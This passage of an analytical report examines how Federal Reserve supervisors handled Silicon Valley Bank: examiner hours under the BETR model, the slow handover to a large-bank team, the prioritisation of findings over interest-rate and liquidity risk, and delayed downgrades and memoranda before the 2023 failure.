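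The Federal Reserve reported that supervisory hours on SVB were already falling between 2017 and 2019, while the firm was growing rapidly, so the pandemic does not explain that decline. It also noted some pressure at the time to reduce the burden on firms with less than $100 billion in assets.

The threefold increase in hours between 2019 and 2022 did little more than restore the earlier ratio of hours to assets (last column). Hours need not rise in proportion to assets, because a bank that doubles its Treasury holdings does not give examiners twice as much to inspect. But large-bank supervision is meant to be more intensive than regional supervision.

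More examiner hours might not have changed the outcome. In 2018, regional examiners spent more time on SVB than in either of the next two years, yet they rated its liquidity strong. What they examined and knew about similar banks probably mattered as much as how long they spent. The OIG published only totals for hours actually worked, so it is unclear how much of the extra 3,000 hours went to liquidity.

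### Whether examiners could overrule the model

Staff disagreed about whether the recommended hours were binding. Some told the OIG that an examination team could challenge BETR's output and ask for an exception. Others believed they had to accept it, and one Reserve Bank employee called the recommended hours "a detrimental handcuff".

The Board's letter introducing BETR supports the first group. It described the metrics as a starting point. Examiners were expected to use their judgement, moving a risk to a different tier if they knew of a reason to and recording why in their working papers. The hours San Francisco spent also show that nobody enforced the recommendation as a ceiling.

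But the second group was describing how the system worked in practice. A Reserve Bank official told the OIG that examination teams across the Federal Reserve were expected to keep their hours close to the recommended number. A Board official said that if San Francisco had done what it was supposed to do, it would have followed BETR, which would not have allowed for the work SVB needed. The Board's staff graded each Reserve Bank's supervision every year, so managers had good reason to care about this expectation regardless of what the letter allowed.

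The letter also left it to examiners to justify a change. To move SVB's liquidity into a higher tier, an examiner would have had to argue that a bank with a top liquidity rating and a large stock of government bonds deserved more scrutiny. The same Board official said that because SVB had so much liquidity, the regional examiners did not look at its risk management in detail.

The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Bank Exams Tailored to Risk Process Promotes Risk-Focused Supervision* (2025) suggests that examiners can overrule BETR when they understand it. The evaluation covered examinations of community banks by the New York, Kansas City and San Francisco Reserve Banks in 2022 and 2023, and found that examiners adjusted the suggested tiers, hours and procedures to fit individual banks. The OIG concluded that the process helped direct resources to the right places, although some staff wanted to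 understand the models better and had received too little training. It also suggested that the Board consider guidance for banks with unusual business models. Because the evaluation did not cover regional banks, it supports using BETR for the community banks it was built for but doesn't show what San Francisco's managers were free to do in 2019.

### The pause of 2020

When the pandemic began in March 2020, the Federal Reserve paused on-site work at regional banks. It then ranked its supervisory tasks in five tiers, set out in a Board plan that July. The first two tiers included no work on regional banks. High-risk work on those banks was in the third tier, and moderate-risk and low-risk work was in the fourth.

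The Federal Reserve ranked SVB as low-risk. The ranking was designed to find banks that the pandemic would hurt, such as those with many loans to hotels and restaurants, and SVB's customers in technology and private equity were much less exposed. The ranking was sensible as a forecast of loan losses, but it did not account for growth, and SVB grew by 63% in 2020 because the pandemic economy was so good for its customers.

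San Francisco cancelled five target examinations of the bank: two on asset quality (mainly the soundness of its loans), and one each on the Bank Secrecy Act (the main US law against money laundering), international business and non-banking activities. None of the five covered liquidity or interest-rate risk, the weaknesses that brought SVB down, though the pause did reduce supervisors' contact with the bank. Examiners kept up continuous monitoring, and in November 2020 they began the annual full-scope examination, after which they again rated liquidity as strong.

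### The handover between teams

SVB's move to the large-bank portfolio required a new team as well as new rules. The dates below come from the OIG, except for the date of the July handover, which comes from the Federal Reserve.

| Date | Step | Months since the bank passed $100bn |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Bank's assets first exceed $100bn | 0 |
| 9 March 2021 | San Francisco asks the Board for 12 more staff, for a total of 20 | 3 |
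| 24 March 2021 | San Francisco starts looking for a lead examiner | 3 |
| May 2021 | Board approves six of the posts, for the 2021 forecast | 5 |
| June 2021 | Board approves the other six, for the 2022 forecast; San Francisco chooses the lead examiner | 6 |
| July 2021 | Regional team finishes its ratings and hands over | 7 |
| August 2021 | Lead examiner picks two senior managers; examination of liquidity begins | 8 |
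| December 2021 | Board produces an internal guide to such transitions | 12 |
| August 2022 | Team complete | 20 |
| March 2023 | Bank fails | 27 |

SVB met the legal test for stricter standards in June 2021, but its complete team of examiners was not in place until August 2022. The staffing gap is usually given as the 14 months between those dates. It is 17 months if counted from San Francisco's request and 20 months if counted from when the bank passed $100 billion in assets. The complete team supervised SVB for about seven months before the bank failed.

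After the request, approval by the Board took about three months and recruitment took another 14. The approval process was clumsy, since San Francisco had to follow up on its request and the Board assigned half of the posts to the next year's forecast, which may have delayed hiring for them. But an instant approval would have saved only about three months, and San Francisco could have saved more by asking before the bank crossed the threshold.

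Most of SVB's growth came while the team was small. Its assets rose from about $161 billion in June 2021 to about $209 billion at the end of that year, then to $211 billion in August 2022. The plan for 20 staff was made when the latest year-end accounts showed assets of $114 billion, or $5.7 billion per person. By the time the team was complete, SVB had about $10.5 billion in assets per person.

The two official accounts describe the finished team differently but probably agree. The OIG found the dedicated team and an associated risk team fully staffed in August 2022. The Federal Reserve counted 15 full-time employees on the dedicated team in December 2022 and five on a financial resilience team, for a total of 20, the number San Francisco had planned.

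#### No joint work beforehand

The large-bank section could have learned about SVB before taking over its supervision. Its leaders joined internal discussions about the bank in early 2021, but the OIG found no evidence that any large-bank examiner took part in an SVB examination before the transfer.

The OIG again cited the lack of guidance and the fear of applying large-bank rules early. These reasons explain the late start better than they explain the slow hiring. They are also less convincing for the first liquidity examination, in which examiners assessed SVB against guidance from 2010 and 2012. The 2012 guidance, on stress testing, was for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, so it had applied to SVB for years. Large-bank specialists could have done much the same examination in 2020 without holding SVB to any rule that did not yet cover it.

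The Board's guide of December 2021 filled only part of the gap. It called for setting up a new team as promptly as possible but gave no deadline. It also advised Reserve Banks to consult the budget offices and look at the size of teams at similar firms.

In 2022 the Board's staff described San Francisco's supervisory planning for the transition as effective and agile, and praised the new team's ability. They rated San Francisco's large-bank programme "Effective" for 2021 and "Strong" for 2022. Those grades may have been fair to the people involved, who were building a team while inspecting a difficult bank, but they did not show that the process was too slow.

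#### What the gap cost

The OIG concluded that the slow formation of the team and the lack of collaboration left gaps in supervision and an inaccurate picture of SVB's condition. The evidence for the inaccurate picture is stronger. In May 2021 the regional examiners rated the bank's liquidity as strong, but by November an examination that began in August had produced six findings on how SVB managed liquidity. The bank had not changed that much in six months, so the May rating was probably wrong.

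San Francisco's examiners found serious liquidity weaknesses quickly, even though the new team had little more than a lead examiner and two senior managers. The staffing gap probably slowed what followed, because newcomers had to build their own understanding of SVB before they felt able to contradict their colleagues' recent ratings. The Federal Reserve's account supports this, listing the time that large-bank supervisors spent learning about the firm among the reasons for delay.

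### The recommendations and their progress

The OIG made seven recommendations in September 2023, and the Board agreed to all of them. The OIG asked the Board to assess whether the BETR model was appropriate for regional banks, especially those that were large, complex, fast-growing or dependent on one type of customer. The Board replied that it might stop using BETR for some or all regional banks, and would add controls for unusual risks wherever it kept the model. The OIG also asked for training to help regional examiners vary their approach, and for supervisory plans that reacted faster to the main risks. The Board set a deadline of the end of 2024 for this work and for the guidance on transitions between portfolios.

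The Board missed the deadline. Nine months later, on 30 September 2025, five of the seven recommendations were still open, including those on BETR and on transitions, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Open Recommendations Made to the Board of Governors*. Their status was "agency action", which means the Board had reported starting work on them. The two closed recommendations concerned planning and the balance of attention within the large-bank portfolio.

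The OIG also made related recommendations after the failure of Silvergate, which announced its closure two days before SVB failed. Silvergate was far smaller than SVB, and the relevant threshold was the $10 billion line between community and regional banks. The OIG asked the Board to set up new teams faster for banks approaching that line, and to issue guidance on how examiners should recognise and respond to dangerously rapid growth. These recommendations were also still open in September 2025, so the Board had not yet finished its guidance on growing banks at either threshold.

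The Board has made some progress on training for BETR. One of the two recommendations in the 2025 evaluation of community banks was still open on 31 March 2026, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The open recommendation called for training on how the models work and how to use them to plan an examination.

### Supervision staffing in 2026

While this work was unfinished, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told employees on 30 October 2025 that she planned to cut the Board's Division of Supervision and Regulation by about 30%. Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) quoted a memo that set a target of roughly 350 employees by the end of 2026, down from an authorised headcount of nearly 500. Authorised posts can be vacant, so fewer people may leave than the difference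 of nearly 150. The division was to shrink mainly through attrition, retirements and voluntary departures. Zawya's *Fed's Bowman plans to cut bank supervision unit by about 30%* reported that the Federal Reserve also planned to cut its total workforce of roughly 24,000 by about 10% over several years.

The 30% cut applies to the division in Washington, but most bank examiners work for the Reserve Banks, so it would not by itself remove examiners from a team like SVB's. However, the Washington division endorses requests for extra staff, takes part in decisions on large banks' ratings and runs the programme that monitors the industry for warning signs. Having fewer people there could further delay the steps that were already slow in 2021.

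Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, objected more broadly in November 2025, arguing that the cuts would impair supervisors' ability to act quickly and forcefully, and that the Federal Reserve had needed nearly a decade to build up its capacity (Free Malaysia Today, *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount*, 2025). Former regulators gave a similar warning in Central Banking's *Bowman’s Fed may limp on by after staff cuts*. Bowman argues that a leaner division, with examiners who concentrate on material financial risks, would work better. SVB gives each side some support, because its supervisors were short of people for most of 2021 but also spent many hours on matters other than the two risks that destroyed the bank.

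It is unclear how far the reduction has gone. The Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter to Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, requesting staff numbers at the Board and at each of the twelve Reserve Banks. The Reserve Bank figures would show whether examiner numbers were falling. Bowman completed the reorganisation of her division in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026). A Reuters report that October, published in The Standard as *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*, said she had reduced staff but gave no number.

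The same report described a larger change, which Bowman announced on 6 October 2026. Five regions would replace the twelve Reserve Bank districts as the units of supervision, with one leader responsible for all supervisory work in each region. Bowman expected to start interviewing candidates for these posts early in 2027. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) noted that examiners would stay in their current locations and keep their current banks. Larger regions might make it easier to lend large-bank specialists to a growing bank's supervisory team, if the new leaders can move staff between Reserve Banks without the kind of approval San Francisco had to seek in 2021.

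## Choosing which risks to examine first

Examiners spent extra hours on SVB in 2022 but never did a dedicated review of its interest rate risk. When the bank failed, its managers were working through a long list of findings, about half of them on computer systems and outside suppliers.

### What the findings were about

The Federal Reserve issued 54 supervisory findings to SVB and its holding company from 2019 onwards. It counted 31 as still open at the end of 2022, although its published list runs to 10 March 2023 and includes one finding from that January. The count leaves out four findings on consumer compliance. The table groups the 31 by subject.

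| Subject | Open findings | Of which urgent (MRIAs) | When issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology and security | 13 | 5 | June 2019 to December 2022 |
| Liquidity | 6 | 2 | November 2021 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 | 0 | August 2021 to August 2022 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 | 3 | May 2022 |
| Outside suppliers | 2 | 2 | February 2021 and January 2023 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | 0 | June 2022 |
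| Interest-rate risk | 1 | 0 | November 2022 |
| Trust services | 1 | 0 | November 2022 |

Newell (2023) sorted the findings in the same way in *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell*, given to a House subcommittee. Newell is a banking lawyer and a senior fellow at the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, though he testified in a personal capacity. Technology and suppliers account for 15 of the 31 findings, and liquidity and interest rates for seven. The imbalance was greater in the bank's last nine months, from June 2022 onwards, when examiners opened 13 of the findings. Eight of those concerned technology or suppliers, and one concerned interest rates.

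These counts are only a rough guide to where examiners spent their time. Technology problems can take years to fix, so they accumulate on a list of open findings. The list also omits the 23 findings that examiners had closed, which must include the liquidity finding of March 2019. Newell complained that the Federal Reserve had published examination letters only on subjects linked to the failure, so outsiders could not tell how much effort went into other subjects.

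The length of the list may itself have done harm. Newell argued that examiners set SVB's deadlines according to how much work each finding required, not how important it was. Banks know that supervisors treat old findings as a sign of bad management, so managers have a reason to deal with the oldest first. The seven oldest at SVB all concerned technology or suppliers. According to the Federal Reserve's dates, only nine open findings were older than those on liquidity, not more than half as Newell claimed.

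### Trusting the bank's financial results

The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the two teams that examined SVB made opposite errors. The regional team gave too much weight to financial results, which staff told the inspector general was typical of how the Federal Reserve supervised regional banks. In its April 2020 report, for example, the team noted that some very large depositors were moving large sums in and out, but a $6 billion liquidity buffer reassured the examiners. They described the deposit base as generally well diversified and rated liquidity 1. In May 2021 they gave the same rating and pointed out that liquid assets had risen to 51% of total assets because deposits had grown.

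That ratio is misleading for a bank like SVB. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, half of them liquid. Start-ups deposit another $20 billion, and the bank puts it all into Treasury bonds. Its liquid assets rise from 50% to 58% of the total. But its customers can now withdraw $20 billion more without notice, and the bonds may have lost value by the time the bank has to sell them.

Examiners then checked less because of the good rating. The Federal Reserve told regional examiners to review an area more lightly if its risk seemed low or its management satisfactory. One examiner typically covered several subjects, and in some cases had two to three weeks to review interest-rate risk, the bond portfolio, liquidity and the bank's models. Such a light review was unlikely to find anything that would lower the rating. The Federal Reserve later described the examiners' reliance on strong earnings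 and the absence of losses as backward-looking.

SVB's managers have since said that the ratings reassured them. *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that SVB's former chief financial officer testified in June 2026, at a trial over the FDIC's claims of mismanagement, that the bank had consistently received satisfactory ratings. The defense has every reason to say this, but it accurately describes what supervisors told the bank until August 2022.

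### Trusting in better processes

The large-bank team that took over in 2021 concentrated on the committees, plans, models, limits and internal audit that SVB used to manage its risks. Poor risk management may not show up in a bank's accounts until it has done damage, so checking the controls gives examiners a chance to catch trouble earlier. The approach worked well at first, when the liquidity examination of August 2021 exposed weaknesses that the regional team had missed for years.

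However, the examiners did not ask what those weaknesses implied about the bank's actual position. They found that SVB's internal stress test was too mild, which made it hard to tell whether the bank had enough liquid assets, yet in August 2022 they wrote that its liquidity buffer was sufficient. They also took comfort from the 64% of the bank's assets held in cash and fixed-income securities, almost all of the latter issued by the Treasury or government agencies. The regional team had reasoned in much the same way, and by August 2022 the bonds had lost billions of dollars in value.

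SVB had meanwhile rebuilt its stress test in response to the findings. The new version showed that at the end of August 2022 the bank was about $18 billion short of what it would need to survive 30 days of stress, and that at the end of September it was about $23 billion short for 90 days. Managers and supervisors both called the 30-day gap "operational", meaning that SVB owned enough bonds but had not arranged enough ways to turn them into cash in time. The distinction matters little in a run, because the bank has to pay depositors within hours or days.

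### The warnings about interest rates

SVB measured its exposure to interest rates in two ways. Net interest income is the interest a bank receives minus the interest it pays, usually projected over a year. The economic value of equity is the present value of what the bank expects to receive minus the present value of what it expects to pay. The income measure looked healthy when rates rose because most of SVB's deposits paid no interest. The economic value measure reflected the longer-term damage from old, low-paying bonds, and it breached the bank's own limits for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022. Examiners saw breaches in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations but issued no finding about them.

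The economic value measure depends heavily on a guess about depositors. If a bank has assets A with an average duration of D₁ years, and deposits L that it expects to behave like debt with a duration of D₂ years, a one-point rise in rates lowers its economic value by roughly

(D₁ × A − D₂ × L) / 100

If interest rates rose by one percentage point, a bank with $200 billion in assets with a duration of three years and $185 billion in deposits with a duration of two years would lose about $2.3 billion. If its managers assumed that depositors would stay longer and raised the deposit duration to three years, the estimated loss would fall to about $0.5 billion without the bank selling any bonds. (These numbers are illustrative, not SVB's.) SVB made this kind of change to its deposit assumptions in April 2022, when rising rates were giving customers more reason to move their money. The bank had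 discussed the idea with supervisors in January, and they recorded no concerns.

The Federal Reserve Board's surveillance section, which tracks data across the banking system, was more worried. It began to identify rising rates as a risk in late 2020. In June 2022 it issued a special report that listed SVB's holding company among the firms with the highest unrealised losses. In the report, the section cautioned that firms with many held-to-maturity bonds might have to sell them at sizeable losses if depositors withdrew a lot of money, which is close to what SVB faced nine months later. The section also put the company on a watch list and warned that a downgrade was likely.

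San Francisco's examiners had access to these reports but did not change their priorities. In November 2022 they did issue a finding that SVB's interest-rate simulations were unreliable. The model had forecast that net interest income would rise with interest rates, but income fell as customers moved their money into accounts that paid interest. In December, examiners assessed how SVB would cope with a recession and named liquidity as its greatest exposure. In February 2023, staff used SVB as an example in a presentation to the Board on banks at risk from higher rates. SVB's unrealised losses had equalled 110% of its capital in the third quarter of 2022, and the bank had lost nearly 8% of its deposits since rates began to rise.

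The team had discussed an interest-rate examination for 2022 but postponed it to put governance and liquidity first. The OIG says it was moved to May 2023, while the Federal Reserve, in its own account, says the third quarter of that year. One staff member told the OIG that the team had proposed an in-depth review but that serious problems in risk management and internal audit took priority. SVB's satisfactory rating for market risk also made the review seem less pressing, because supervisors plan their work around areas with poor ratings or open findings. By early March 2023 the Federal Reserve had started reviews of liquidity practices, credit risk and cybersecurity, but not the interest-rate examination.

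The warnings that mattered are easier to identify now than they were in 2022. Many banks had large unrealised losses that year, and most survived. SVB differed because nearly all its deposits were also uninsured, which made it much more likely to have to sell its bonds. Supervisors had the figures for both but did not consider them together. According to the OIG, as late as January 2023, staff discussing the bank's ratings did not appear to take its uninsured deposits into account.

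An interest-rate review would have been most useful in the first months of 2022. The losses on SVB's held-to-maturity bonds were still small, and the bank was only beginning to remove its hedges in March. NBC Palm Springs reports that Starling concluded supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's main vulnerabilities by that month. A review that began after the June warning would have come after much of the damage, but it would still have given SVB more time to raise capital.

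### Did any finding address the main risks?

In a speech in Bangkok on 14 October 2026, Michelle Bowman said that none of the 54 findings addressed SVB's core interest-rate and liquidity risks, according to The Ritz Herald. She also called on regulators abroad to focus on material risks rather than "less valuable work" (Jarvis, 2026, *Fed's Bowman Says Regulators Must Focus On Material Risks*).

Taken literally, the claim about the 54 findings is wrong. Six of the open findings were about liquidity and one about interest-rate risk, and examiners had issued an earlier liquidity finding in March 2019. In one of the urgent findings of November 2021, examiners noted that SVB's recent inflows were concentrated in uninsured deposits.

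None of the seven open findings required SVB to hold more cash, own fewer long-term bonds or rely less on uninsured depositors. The liquidity findings called for a better project plan, stronger independent review, a harsher stress test, a closer analysis of deposits, new limits and a more realistic plan for emergency funding. The interest-rate finding required SVB to test its model against actual results and correct it. Newell noted that the bank had 45 days to reply and nearly eight months, until about July 2023, to finish. He added that a corrected model would only have confirmed what SVB's own filings already showed, that it was dangerously exposed to rising rates.

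But some of these findings were relevant to the real danger. Examiners had criticised SVB for not testing its emergency sources of cash, and in March 2023 the bank could not move its bonds to the discount window quickly enough to borrow against them. Newell accepted that this finding and the one on analysing deposits concerned substantive weaknesses. The finding on the stress test also led SVB to produce the figures that revealed its shortfall. In early 2023, examiners reviewing the new test questioned its assumption that many depositors would wait more than 30 days to withdraw their money. In the worst case, moving those withdrawals into the first 30 days would have added $27 billion to that month's outflows. Questioning a bank's methods can therefore produce an estimate of its financial condition, if someone calculates the amounts involved.

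Bowman described this record more accurately in an earlier speech, published by the Federal Reserve, when she said that supervisors had "failed to sufficiently identify, understand, and act upon" the material risks and that "more findings do not equal better supervision".

### Examiners as management consultants

Newell's broader criticism was that supervision had come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting", in which examiners judged how a bank was organised but relied on the bank to measure its own risks. He pointed out that San Francisco's examiners criticised SVB's interest-rate model only after the bank's results had contradicted it, which suggests that they had no independent estimate. He also cited a 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that recommended studying banks' systems less and assessing risk itself more. If he is right, the problem long predates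 the 2018 rule changes.

Bowman has based her reforms on a similar argument. According to Bowman's *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, the Federal Reserve published operating principles in October 2025 that direct its staff to identify material financial risks and require banks to fix them early. In a February 2026 speech (Federal Reserve, 2026), she said that examiners should ask what could make a bank fail instead of whether its policies were properly documented. She also said that all existing examination programmes would continue.

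Defenders of the older approach reply that weak governance was a cause of SVB's failure. In *Supervision With Speed, Force, And Agility*, Barr named the first cause as the managers' failure to manage the bank's risks and the board's failure to oversee them. He argued that supervisors should check a bank's governance and controls as well as its capital and liquidity.

The Federal Reserve's review strongly supports this argument. When SVB's board stated how much risk it would accept, it included only the income measure and tested it only against falling rates. The board's risk committee heard about the breaches of the economic value limits, but there is no evidence that the full board did. Internal auditors had criticised the interest-rate models since December 2020 but lacked the standing to force a change. The group that was supposed to challenge the bank's financial decisions mostly collaborated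 with the people who made them. SVB removed its hedges under these conditions, and a stronger risk function might have stopped it.

The two positions are compatible if we consider how long each kind of remedy takes. SVB began preparing its risk management for large-bank rules in 2020, but an internal assessment in August 2022 still showed gaps. The bank took from April to December 2022 to replace its chief risk officer, and its bond losses multiplied that year. Governance was a sensible priority in 2018 and 2019, when the regional examiners were too lenient about it. By the spring of 2022, the bonds and deposits needed attention first, because better committees could not have repaired the balance sheet in time.

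To concentrate on material risks, examiners also have to recognise them early. Bowman said too many findings concern matters such as "immaterial limit exceedances", and FindKnowDo's *Fed Vice Chair Details Plan to Tailor Bank Regulation and Supervision* reported that the Federal Reserve would review all its outstanding safety and soundness findings. SVB's breaches of its economic value limits were the most direct sign of the risk in its bond portfolio, but in 2020, when interest rates were very low and the bank was reporting record results, an examiner could easily have classed them as immaterial.

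## Moving from a finding to a downgrade and an order

SVB's supervisors had issued dozens of findings by the time the bank failed, but no enforcement actions. The findings had become more severe, with no MRIAs in 2018 or 2019, two in 2020, five in 2021 and six in 2022, according to GAO's *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023). Supervisors planned to go beyond findings three times, in early 2021, autumn 2021 and August 2022. They dropped the first plan, carried out the second about ten months late and never finished the third.

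### The escalation ladder

Each step on the Federal Reserve's ladder demands more of a bank than the one below it.

| Step | When supervisors generally use it | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Finding (MRA) | The bank can fix the weakness in the normal course of business | A written demand with a time frame |
| Urgent finding (MRIA) | The weakness is serious and needs the board's attention at once | A short or immediate deadline |
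| Rating downgrade | Examiners no longer accept their earlier judgement of the bank | Loss of "well managed" status if the bank falls to 3 or the holding company to Deficient-1 |
| Informal action, such as an MOU | Overall CAMELS rating of 3, or a Deficient-1 | Written commitments by the bank, which stay confidential |
| Formal action, such as a written agreement, cease-and-desist order or fine | Overall CAMELS rating of 4 or 5 | Legally binding requirements or penalties |
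| Closure | The bank is insolvent, cannot pay its depositors or is critically short of capital | The authority that chartered the bank closes it, and the FDIC can become receiver |

Ratings therefore largely determine which kind of enforcement supervisors consider. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (March 2024) also lists ten factors that examiners should weigh before recommending enforcement, including the number of open findings, their importance to the bank's safety, and whether managers have fixed earlier problems on time. None of the factors has a numerical threshold. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that SVB had three times as many findings as the average firm in the large-bank portfolio, but the guidance did not specify how many would justify an MOU.

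More people have to agree on a bank's ratings as it grows. For a regional bank, the Reserve Bank's examiners discuss proposed ratings with a Board analyst, whereas a national committee reviews large banks.

### The dropped memorandum of early 2021

In November 2020, regional examiners and their Californian counterparts began examining SVB's information technology. They judged the technology function less than satisfactory, and in February 2021 they issued three matters requiring immediate attention (MRIAs), on technology risk, IT assets and outside vendors. The lead examiner told SVB's managers that the team was pursuing an enforcement action. The San Francisco Fed and the Board's regional-bank staff were considering a memorandum of understanding (MOU) and downgrading the management rating from 2 to 3.

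According to the Federal Reserve OIG, San Francisco learned that the Board's Legal Division would have to review the MOU because the holding company had more than $50 billion in assets. Board staff from the regional and large-bank sections also debated whether an IT examination could justify a lower management rating. After consulting California's officials, the Board and San Francisco decided to monitor SVB's progress without an MOU or a downgrade. The Federal Reserve said more bluntly that staff dropped the matter because they felt policymakers would not pursue it at the time.

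The doubt about the rating was reasonable, since the management score covers the whole bank and technology is only one part. But examiners were finding similar weaknesses elsewhere. In their May 2021 report, they noted that SVB's growth was outpacing its risk management and made two more findings on the subject, but they kept the management rating at 2. Monitoring did not solve the technology problems either. Two of the three MRIAs were still open when the bank failed, 25 months after examiners had called for immediate attention.

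The downgrade accompanying an MOU on technology could have mattered more than the MOU itself, which would not have changed SVB's bonds or deposits. The large-bank team would have inherited a management rating of 3 instead of having to overturn a recent satisfactory one. SVB might also have lost its "well managed" status about a year and a half earlier, while it was still expanding.

### The deferred downgrades of autumn 2021

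The large-bank team began its first ratings cycle on 7 September 2021, while its liquidity examination was still under way. The regional team had rated the bank satisfactory in May and the holding company satisfactory in July. The large-bank team proposed lowering the bank's liquidity rating, and discussed lowering its management rating and giving the holding company a Deficient-1 for governance and controls. Board and Reserve Bank staff vetted these changes in October and November and decided that they did not yet have enough support for them. Supervisors put off the new ratings by six months to examine governance and look for the root causes of the problems.

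SVB received the formal downgrades on 17 August 2022, about ten months after the vetting began. The governance examination accounts for only part of the delay:

- from mid-October 2021 to 14 March 2022, when the examination began: five months;
- from then until examiners sent their findings on 31 May: 11 weeks;
- from the findings to the ratings letter of 17 August: another 11 weeks.

Supervisors spent most of the time waiting to begin the examination and turning its results into ratings. They told SVB's directors about the new ratings on 21 July, which shortens the last interval by four weeks.

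The new team had some reason to wait. A supervisor who reverses a colleague's rating within months should be able to show that the bank has changed or that the colleague was wrong, and the team had not yet examined SVB's governance. The examination then produced detailed evidence about the board, risk management and internal audit, which made the later downgrade easier to defend. It also confirmed what the team had suspected in the autumn.

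The May rating deserved less weight than its date suggested, though, because it rested on work that examiners had begun the previous November. The liquidity downgrade did not depend on the governance review, since the team had finished its liquidity examination by 2 November 2021. Supervisors could have issued it separately, but a cut from 1 to 2 would have left the rating satisfactory and triggered nothing. The consequences depended on the management and governance ratings.

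SVB began making changes before it was downgraded. In January 2022, San Francisco Fed officials told SVB's board that it had to address the problems urgently. Federal Reserve staff told GAO that criticism at this meeting prompted the bank to replace its chief risk officer, and that supervisors first heard that month of the plan to name a new board chair. This is the best evidence that supervisors lost less than ten months of pressure on the bank by deferring the downgrade. But interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and SVB removed its hedges that year, before the new ratings reached it.

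In May 2022, the San Francisco Fed gave SVB seven more months to resolve one of the liquidity MRIAs from the previous November. Supervisors credited the bank with prompt action and material progress, but said it needed time to finish the changes and show that they would last. That may have been a fair account of the work, but the extension meant that a finding for immediate attention would stay open for more than a year. It also sent the bank a milder message than the three new MRIAs that supervisors issued that month about its inability to manage its risks.

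### The memorandum that stayed a draft

The letter of 17 August 2022 announced that San Francisco and California's regulator planned an MOU. It would have covered the weaknesses found in the 2021 liquidity and 2022 governance examinations, and was meant to hold directors and executives accountable for the underlying causes. Staff began work on it after presenting the ratings to SVB's board in July, and brought in the Federal Reserve Board's supervision and legal divisions in late August. When SVB failed 205 days after the letter, staff were preparing to send the draft back to California's regulator for another review.

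Four groups had to agree on the MOU's text: the San Francisco Reserve Bank, two divisions of the Board and California's regulator. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that this process takes time. It also said the participants were considering whether upcoming examinations would add to the draft, which was a more avoidable reason for delay. San Francisco began eight more examinations of SVB between the August letter and the bank's failure, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's list, which excludes consumer compliance. At a large bank another examination is nearly always about to start, so waiting for the next one can delay an MOU indefinitely. Supervisors could probably have signed an MOU based on the August findings and added to it later.

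Examiners repeated the pattern with the rating for market risk, which covers exposure to interest rates. In October 2022, they proposed to keep it at 2. They met again in November, after SVB reported falling interest income, and proposed lowering it to 3. They told the bank about the related finding on its interest-rate model but planned to communicate the lower rating with the others in the first quarter of 2023, and SVB failed before they did.

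| Step | Supervisors proposed or announced it | Outcome | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOU on technology, with management rating of 3 | February 2021 | Dropped; management fell to 3 in August 2022 for broader reasons | 18 months to the downgrade |
| Lower liquidity rating; discussion of management and governance | October 2021 | Issued 17 August 2022 | About 10 months |
| MOU on governance and liquidity | 17 August 2022 | Still a draft at failure | Almost 7 months |
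| Market-risk rating of 3 | November 2022 | Not issued before failure | About 4 months |

These intervals allow a rough estimate of how much time earlier downgrades would have given SVB. In January 2023 the Board expected to issue the MOU by the end of March, about seven and a half months after the downgrades. If supervisors had issued the downgrades in mid-November 2021 and taken just as long over the MOU, SVB would have signed it around the end of June 2022. Interest rates had already been rising for more than three months by then, but the bank would have had eight months left to respond, whereas it actually failed before the MOU was issued.

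SVB might not have used those months well. The MOU would have repeated demands that examiners had already made in findings, mostly for better plans and controls. Having directors commit to them in writing would have had some value, but nothing in the official accounts suggests that the draft required SVB to change its balance sheet.

### Restrictions on a firm that was "not well managed"

One consequence of the downgrades did take effect. In September 2022 the Board notified SVB that neither the bank nor its holding company was well managed, citing the Deficient-1 and the bank's ratings of 3 for management and overall. US law gives well-managed holding companies more freedom to enter financial businesses beyond ordinary banking. The letter barred SVB from some of these activities, including buying control of financial companies or shares in them. It also required the holding company to sign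 an agreement to correct the deficiencies.

The restrictions followed the downgrade within weeks because the law attached them to the rating, so supervisors did not have to negotiate the terms with the bank. But they were a poor fit for SVB's problems. They limited expansion through acquisitions, whereas SVB had grown mainly by taking deposits and buying bonds, and its deposits were already shrinking by September 2022. The restrictions did not stop it from removing hedges or make it hold more cash.

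### The ratings in force at failure

The August 2022 ratings were still in force on 10 March 2023. The table shows some of them alongside the bank's condition near the end of 2022.

| CAMELS component | Rating | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3 | Failed ten weeks after the end of the year |
| Management | 3 | Open MRIAs on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| Liquidity | 2 | 94% of deposits uninsured; clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion during the year, or 12.5% of their balances |
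| Market risk | 2 | Unreliable interest-rate model and no hedges |
| Capital | 2 | Unrealised losses on held-to-maturity bonds equal to 89% of the bank's core capital |

Examiners had rated SVB "less than satisfactory" because of its management, but still rated every financial component satisfactory. The holding company's ratings followed the same pattern. In October 2022 the San Francisco Fed confirmed the holding company's top grade for capital, after a review that focused on internal audit and on how firms projected loan losses under stress.

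Even if supervisors had carried out every planned step on time, SVB would probably have faced an MOU rather than an order. In January 2023 staff proposed a 3 for market risk but did not propose lowering liquidity from 2. An overall 3 would still have pointed to an informal action, since the Federal Reserve generally uses formal orders at 4 or 5. Slow procedure delayed the MOU, but supervisors were never on course to issue an order, because examiners had misjudged the bank's financial condition.

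### Prompt corrective action

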